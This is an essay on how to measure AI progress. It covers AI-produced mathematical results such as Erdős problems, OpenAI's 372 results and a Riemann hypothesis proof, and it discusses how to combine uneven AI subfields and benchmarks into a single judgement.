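According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the first historically significant proof by an AI model came on 20 May. In 1946 Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed the limit, using tools from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

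In October OpenAI published a faster way to multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. According to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the best method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices took about n^2.8074 steps in 1969, n^2.3755 in 1990 and n^2.371339 in 2024, and people had found every improvement. Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* that the new exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The new method lowered the exponent about 29 times as much as all the improvements from 1990 to 2024 combined.

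The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes are below x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most roughly √x. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, so if the hypothesis is true, the estimate for them is off by at most around 100 million. In October OpenAI's model proved a much weaker limit of roughly x^(7/8), which allows an error of about 100 trillion.

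On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day.

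### Successes without a count of failures

These results show that AI can solve very hard problems, but not how often it does. On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, each of which it said had cost less than $2,000 to solve. No one had made progress on the main question in any of them for at least a decade. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

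A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that month that the success rate was at most 1–5%. At 5%, ten solutions would take 200 attempts, and each would cost $40,000 rather than $2,000. At 1%, they would take 1,000 attempts and cost $200,000 each. Without knowing the number of attempts, a reader also can't tell whether a run of announcements means the models have improved or companies are trying more problems.

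A test called First Proof did use a fixed number of problems. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten problems, and Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven received a passing grade. That is the combined total for four AI systems, so no single system necessarily solved all seven. Ten problems are also too few to give a precise success rate.

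### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed.

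Special cases can be substantial. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, for instance, is about equations called elliptic curves, each of which has an infinite family of close relatives. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) describes two results that together cover almost all the members of every such family. Whether this counts as no solution or nearly a whole one is a matter of judgement, so it helps to report full and partial solutions separately.

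Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. 机器之心 puts the share with Lean proofs at about 60%, perhaps because it counted partial proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so mistakes had hardly changed the total.

However, the 372 results are not all independent. One is a proof that no program can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, and it relies on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers cite the x^(7/8) result on primes.

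The success rate also depends on the problems. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. If the two rates are for different sets of problems, the difference does not mean the model got worse. The rate depends on how much effort goes into each problem, too. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. Longer attempts might have solved more problems, and the result on primes did not come from the standard procedure.

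Even with a good denominator, 9% measures ability at one point in time, not the rate of progress. OpenAI's most informative use of its 4,000 problems would be to give all of them to its next model with the same amount of computing.

### The hundred most-mentioned problems

The pseudonymous djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four.

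At most 31 problems on this list were solved in 34 years, which is at most about 0.9 a year. Solving 32 in six months is a rate of 64 a year, so mathematicians and AI systems together have been solving problems on the list at least 70 times as fast as before. The list measures progress in mathematics as a whole, so the AI's share of the credit for each solution doesn't matter here.

Ranking problems by mentions leaves the choice to thousands of mathematicians rather than AI companies, and most of these mathematicians wrote their papers before 2026. But solving a problem brings it more mentions. Suppose a problem needs 320 mentions to make the top 100, and AI solves one that has 300. If 40 papers then discuss the solution, the problem joins the list and counts as solved, while another problem that also had 300 mentions stays off it. This mildly biases the list toward solved problems. Counting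 only mentions from before the solutions, such as those up to the end of 2025, would prevent this.

The acceleration is real, though its size is uncertain. Only an enormous bias could explain the result away. If half of the 32 problems were listed only because they had been solved, the other 16 would still be four times the previous record for a whole year. If the count did include recent papers, it would probably favour older solutions even more, because papers have been discussing Fermat's last theorem, solved in the 1990s, for thirty years.

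At a pace of 64 a year, the problems still open on this list would run out within about a year. The pace will more likely slow as the hardest problems are left over, as happens on a benchmark close to saturation.

Neither the list nor a separate count of OpenAI's release supports the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single exception disproves a statement about all numbers or shapes, and a program can search for one, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share as djbinder's AI figure in OpenAI's release, 78 of 372, or 21%, though a rough keyword search by 机器之心 found only about 50. The first two counts probably share many results, so they are not independent.

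### Lists from before 2026

Some lists are too old for their problems to have been chosen with AI in mind. David Hilbert presented one in 1900 and Steve Smale another in 1998, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of its Millennium problems. The table combines the August counts in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* with two later results that Williams reports.

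| List | Entries | Solved by August 2026 | Major solutions since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert (1900) | 28, counting parts separately | 12 | Riemann hypothesis |
| Smale (1998) | 18 | 5 | Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes |
| Millennium (2000) | 7 | 1 | Riemann hypothesis, Navier–Stokes |

The Navier–Stokes problem concerns equations for fluid flow. OpenAI released a solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in November. The Millennium list therefore had one solution in its first 25 years and then two in three months. But the lists overlap so much that a single proof counts toward all three, and they are too short to measure a rate with any precision.

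A longer list gives better statistics, but its problems are less famous. Ben Green has circulated 100 open problems in and around number theory since 2018. Mathematicians solved 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. In roughly the first eight months of 2026, people and AI systems solved two more and half of another.

The old rate would produce about 1.2 solutions in eight months, with roughly a one in eight chance of three or more by luck. Calling the evidence for acceleration in mathematics weak was therefore reasonable in August, but that judgement was out of date by December. The same note found a much sharper acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, and none in the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 Elo points a year on fixed hardware.

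### Why the Erdős problems fell early

AI's gains in mathematics did not come in every area at once. In early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed the state of the field in an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Many of AI's first successes on open problems came from one source, the questions Erdős posed across more than 1,000 papers.

Quanta Magazine gives several reasons. Most of the questions are about number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and networks, which have been more accessible to language models than other areas. They also range from minor puzzles to deep problems, so even a weak model could solve some. Perhaps most importantly, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting them on a website in 2023, and AI companies realised they could use the site as a benchmark.

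AI systems had low success rates at first. In May a team at Google DeepMind reported that its best AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. The team had picked those 353 because somebody had already written them in formal logic.

Counts of solutions on Bloom's site can also mislead. On Christmas Day 2025, two enthusiasts posted an AI proof of Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. When a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 problems marked "open" that winter, it solved four and found old solutions to nine more. A solution rate based on the site therefore reflects both new mathematics and better literature searches. The number of solutions had already risen in 2024, when AI was not an obvious cause, and the website itself may have caused the increase.

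AI solutions also partly replace human ones. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. So subtracting the AI solutions from the total would not give the number of problems people would have solved without AI.

By October the results were spread much more widely, across 17 fields. Comparing the release with ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) gives a rough check for gaps. For that ranking, language models compared problems in pairs and judged which was more important.

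| Field | Share of the top 500 problems | Share of OpenAI's 372 results |
|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 23% | 8% |
| Theoretical computer science | 11% | 11% |
| Combinatorics | 7% | 10% |

Number theory is underrepresented in the release, although it was one of the areas where Erdős problems were solved early. This may mean that its most important problems are harder for AI than the ones Erdős liked to pose. But ProofAtlas defines the field more broadly, and OpenAI may have given its model fewer number theory problems. A fair comparison would need the success rate in each field.

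### A list with levels of significance

Counting every solution equally gives a minor puzzle the same weight as the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI built *FrontierMath: Open Problems* partly to avoid this. *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians sorted the problems into several tiers of significance, and that a fixed set provides "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions. According to the August comment on Understanding AI, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones. This small count was a useful corrective in the same month as OpenAI's ten announcements.

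Even this list has changed. In March, Epoch AI removed a problem that AI had already solved, because a solution would not be worth publishing in its own right. In July it removed another that, in hindsight, was not notable enough. These may have been good decisions, but removing a problem that AI has solved lowers AI's success rate.

Epoch AI also had to decide whether to credit people or AI with solving a problem. In August it credited people with a problem about the symmetries of equations, because one of the authors said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and suggested counting them as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. On a list of 50 problems, relabelling two changes the success rate by four percentage points.

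The collection also includes only problems whose solutions a computer program can check, such as finding an object with certain properties. That leaves out most questions that call for a new theory. Epoch AI wrote in July that even AI's best results had applied known techniques, and that people could tell whether a solution had required something new only by analyzing it afterward.

### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

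On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. But they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating it as a benchmark.

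Solved open problems used to be a good proxy for progress in mathematics because people almost always needed new ideas to solve a famous one. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, ideally until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI system can produce a correct proof without any of this happening.

The Riemann hypothesis, proved ten weeks later, is a good example. Few people can learn much from the proof yet. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". He has explained some of how the proof was found, though, including how he steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late on, according to *AI-assisted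 proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

Mathematicians published a streamlined version of the unit distance result along with the original, and improved on it within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture. Each of these two AI results counts as one solved problem, but so far people have learned far more from the unit distance result.

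Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disputes the medallists' argument in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), replying that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on proofs that no single person can fully absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which is thousands of pages long. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood all 372 would find uses for the ideas, though he adds that people could also leave the understanding to AI models.

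The mathematician William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that the aim of mathematics is human understanding. Understanding therefore belongs to the original definition of the field, alongside the lists of Hilbert and Smale, even though nobody set a threshold for it. This is a reason to doubt that the medallists changed the criteria for progress only once machines could meet some of them.

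The objection matters less for theorem proving as a subfield of AI, where a solved problem is direct evidence of success. For mathematics itself, raters would have to score solutions and understanding separately. They could count a result as understood once people other than its discoverers have used the idea behind it to prove something new, or have taught it in an ordinary graduate course. That usually takes years, so it is too early to say how much progress in understanding mathematics sped up in 2026.

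## How should uneven subfields be combined into one judgement about AI?

Scoring solutions and understanding separately gives mathematics two marks and no overall grade. AI as a whole has the same problem, with many more parts. Suppose that in twenty years five subfields have covered 95, 90, 60, 30 and 10% of the distance to human level. The mean is 57%, the median is 60% and the minimum is 10%. Linear extrapolation gives very different dates, depending on how many subfields have to arrive:

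| What has to reach human level | Slowest subfield needed | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| Any one subfield | 95% | 1 |
| The median subfield | 60% | 13 |
| Four of the five | 30% | 47 |
| All five | 10% | 180 |

Two people could agree on all five scores and still disagree about whether human-level AI is one year away or 180.

The table omits the mean because nothing in particular happens when it reaches 100%. Extrapolating from a mean of 57% gives 15 years, but by then the slowest subfield would have covered only 17.5% of its distance. The mean would reach 100% only because the fastest subfield had reached 167%, and being far better than people at one task doesn't make up for being unable to do another.

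### Which rule fits which view

AI Impacts used the median to turn survey answers into dates, but called its assumptions simplistic. It pointed out that a few subfields might reach human level much earlier than the rest, and that people might by then call the result artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability). It also noted that some subfields needed for AGI may not exist yet; no rule for combining scores can correct for their absence.

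Hanson expects broad human-level AI to require success in most subfields, because he thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general. In his conversation with AI Impacts, he recalled that people in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could surely do anything. "Most" is vague, though. In the example, waiting for half of the subfields takes 13 years, and waiting for four fifths takes 47.

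A third view judges overall progress by the skill that is last to be automated. Suppose a project needs equal amounts of time from five skills, and machines can do four of them instantly. The project still takes a fifth as long as before, and further progress in those four skills can't shorten it. This is therefore the right rule for predicting when machines could do a whole job unaided, but a poor one for judging whether AI is useful, since a translation program helps its users even if no robot can fold a towel.

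Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, make a similar point by comparing a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They divided thinking into ten abilities, following a standard theory of human intelligence, and gave each a weight of 10%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories. They warn that the total can mislead, because a system that couldn't store memories could still score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores.

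Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that the usual rules belong to one family:

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p determines how much high scores can make up for low ones. The formula gives the ordinary mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. For the five subfields, these four values are 57%, 43%, 29% and 10%.

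For GPT-5, Fourati gets an ordinary mean of 58%, a geometric mean of 16% and a harmonic mean of 0%. The 16% is not very meaningful because it depends on how Fourati handled a score of zero. A geometric mean multiplies the scores, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, but replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%.

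The rule also affects the apparent rate of progress. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, its ordinary mean would rise by 3 points, while its geometric mean would jump from 16% to about 55%. (These are scores for a 2025 model that OpenAI has since replaced several times.)

### How much should each subfield count?

Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. A price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, and somebody has to decide how much weight each good gets. A basket from 1992 has no smartphones, while today's basket leaves out things people have stopped buying. Weighting AI's subfields by their importance in the base year misses whatever became important later, and using current weights favours whatever succeeded, because success attracts researchers and users.

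In this invented case, the weights are each subfield's share of researchers:

| Subfield | Weight in base year | Weight now | Progress in first decade | Progress in second decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 10% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Y | 40% | 20% | 14 points | 6 points |
| Z | 10% | 70% | 10 points | 50 points |
| **All, base-year weights** | | | 10.6 points | 8.4 points |
| **All, current weights** | | | 10.6 points | 36.4 points |

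AI's progress slowed when measured with base-year weights, but its pace more than tripled with current weights. Base-year weights give a total of 19%, with 85 years to go, while current weights give 47%, with 23 years to go.

One solution is to weight each decade by the subfields' importance at its start, much as statisticians update the basket every few years. If the weights halfway through were 40, 40 and 20%, the second decade would come to 13.2 points, a mild acceleration. This method lets subfields grow in importance but avoids most selection after the fact, because the weights are set before the results are known. Base-year weights are still better for measuring how far researchers have come towards their original goals.

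Giving everything equal weight doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer then depends on how finely somebody has divided the field. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge this about their own method of combining tests. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same.

### One model, many subfields

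In 1992, a better speech recogniser did not improve theorem proving. Today one language model may translate, write code, read charts and prove theorems, so a single release can raise scores in many subfields at once. This raises the question of whether subfields still advance separately.

Benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So models that rank high in coding tend to rank high in mathematics too.

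But some of this correlation comes from time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on nearly any benchmark, even one that tests a skill unrelated to the others. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

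Model size has a similar effect. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard of language models. A standard statistical method found one dominant ability behind the scores, but this seemed mostly to reflect the number of adjustable values in each model. When Kearns accounted for size separately, the dominant ability disappeared and the analysis fitted the data better. Larger models may be better in every area simply because they have learned more about each one.

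Other studies estimate how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 Epoch AI post, puts it at about half, while *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The two used different tests and methods, so the higher figure doesn't show that models became more alike.

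The share of variation that one factor explains may even have fallen. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds that it was 92% on four benchmarks for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and interprets the drop as growing specialisation. However, the later figure comes from four models, and with so few, one factor has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Several of the benchmarks were also close to saturation by then, which would weaken the correlations even without specialisation.

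More recent evidence suggests that a general level still matters but leaves a lot out. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that scores on other benchmarks put pairs of newer systems in the right order 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same paper, adding a language model's estimate of each score to predictions based on two general factors cut the squared error by 42%, so the two factors had missed a lot of predictable variation.

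### Putting every model on one scale

Ho and colleagues used these correlations to build a single scale. They assume that the score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a benchmark with D = 2 and α = 2, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50%, one with 2.5 scores 73% and one with 3 scores 88%.

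A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best match the known scores. If an old model and a new one were never tested on the same benchmark, a third model that shares a benchmark with each can link them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The method works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained 81% of the variation on average. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scale is less reliable for detecting changes in pace, since the test for a doubling of speed wrongly found one in 38% of simulations with no acceleration.

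The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method and now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The index therefore can't measure what fraction of the distance AI has covered toward human level, unless somebody adds human scores.

The index also leaves out differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Two such models could have the same score but suit quite different work. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software and mathematics, which helps in those two subjects.

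Epoch AI warns that specialised systems may get low scores on the index despite being very capable in their own domain. Many get no score at all, because a chess program or a driverless taxi can't take a written test. The index also leaves out skills that none of its benchmarks measure, so it could rise every month for ten years even if robots made no progress. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

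### Profiles of separate abilities

Researchers call AI abilities jagged when they are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to show how an average can understate the weak spots. The bridge has a sturdy 2-metre span and a flimsy 8-metre span, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the flimsy span, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the walk (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Users of AI could similarly run into its gaps more often than a list of strengths and weaknesses would suggest.

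Adding more supports could shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the longer one. In this model, general improvement shrinks every gap but leaves the pattern just as uneven. That follows from the assumption that an AI system's knowledge becomes denser everywhere at the same rate, but developers who notice a gap can work on it directly.

Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, measured unevenness within one kind of task. They asked 30 versions of language models for as many distinct ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions. Models that produced more ideas on general questions usually produced more on scientific ones too, with a correlation of 0.76, but the two rankings of models differed. Stronger models also varied more from question to question, which Mathur and colleagues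 take as greater jaggedness. Part of this extra variation is probably due to the scale, because a model that doubles its number of ideas on every question also doubles the differences between questions, even though its relative strengths are unchanged.

A more systematic approach is to score each model separately in several areas instead of giving it one total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes ten areas, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would give private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. A system's score in each area would be the percentage of those adults it outperformed.

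The framework has no results yet, only profiles of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking). *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that missing abilities of this kind cause much of the jaggedness. Its example is a chess endgame that the coding agent Claude Code struggled with despite having tools and feedback. A person who keeps failing usually notices and tries something else. The paper concedes that a later model may solve this problem.

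Anyone making a profile also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Hendrycks and colleagues see keeping a huge amount of text in view as a workaround for a model's inability to store new memories. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A model that keeps good notes could therefore look forgetful in the first profile and normal in the second. Testing the whole system is better for predicting what AI can do now, while testing the model alone is better for finding which skill is missing.

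Both sets of categories come from research on people, and AI abilities may not divide the same way. The categories also differ from the subfields of 1992. Machine translation, for example, draws on several of the ten areas, so a profile can't replace a record of progress in translation.

### One ability with lags, or several?

If a single general ability drives progress, weak subfields may be following the same path as the leader, only later. Suppose the subfield at 10% in the first example is eight years behind the leader on that path. It will reach 95% in eight years, whereas linear extrapolation gives 170 years. Using the minimum instead of the median would then change the forecast by years rather than centuries.

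Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

A small piece of evidence favours the contingent view. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern of strength at operating software and weakness in vision and mathematics, which it named "Claudiness". Several Claude models had this pattern, and Anthropic had focused on coding agents. If everything depended on one ability, that focus should have produced exceptional mathematics as well. But the pattern was only borderline significant and described the models of 2025. Williams reported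 that Claude has since helped Levent Alpöge of Anthropic to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

A gap that closes quickly does not by itself show that AI has a general ability. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles among people's more durable advantages, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had solved almost all of them. Margondai and colleagues also observe that where AI has overtaken experts, it has typically gone from well below them to level or better within one or two years. Short lags would produce this pattern, but so would developers choosing a weakness and spending heavily on fixing it. A list of tasks on which AI has overtaken people also leaves out those where it hasn't.

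Developers could separate the two explanations by training copies of one model on a single skill each, then testing every copy on all the other skills. If the deep explanation is right, training on software would also improve translation and clock reading, whereas if the contingent one is right, it would improve only software and closely related skills. Comparing models of the same age and size would also help, since this removes two of the reasons why scores rise together.

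Outsiders can try Epoch AI's suggestion of testing whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that no developer has trained for, follow the general factor. But it is hard to know which benchmarks are unusual for a model, because companies don't publish what they train on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get more attention, so the available examples may make abilities look more independent than they are.

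If weak skills lag behind strong ones, a speed-up in the strong skills should reach the weak ones after a similar delay, without special effort by developers. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in mathematics and programming had not appeared on the machine-learning problems of WeirdML by April 2026. If progress on WeirdML later speeds up while developers still ignore that kind of problem, that would be good evidence for a general ability. A speed-up only after they begin training for it would make the contingent explanation more plausible.

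Different groups of subfields may need to be combined differently. Translation, question answering and programming now use the same models, so they are likely to advance together. Household robots share only some of this technology and still lack recordings of physical movement to train on, so a forecast for AI as a whole should treat robotics as at least partly separate.
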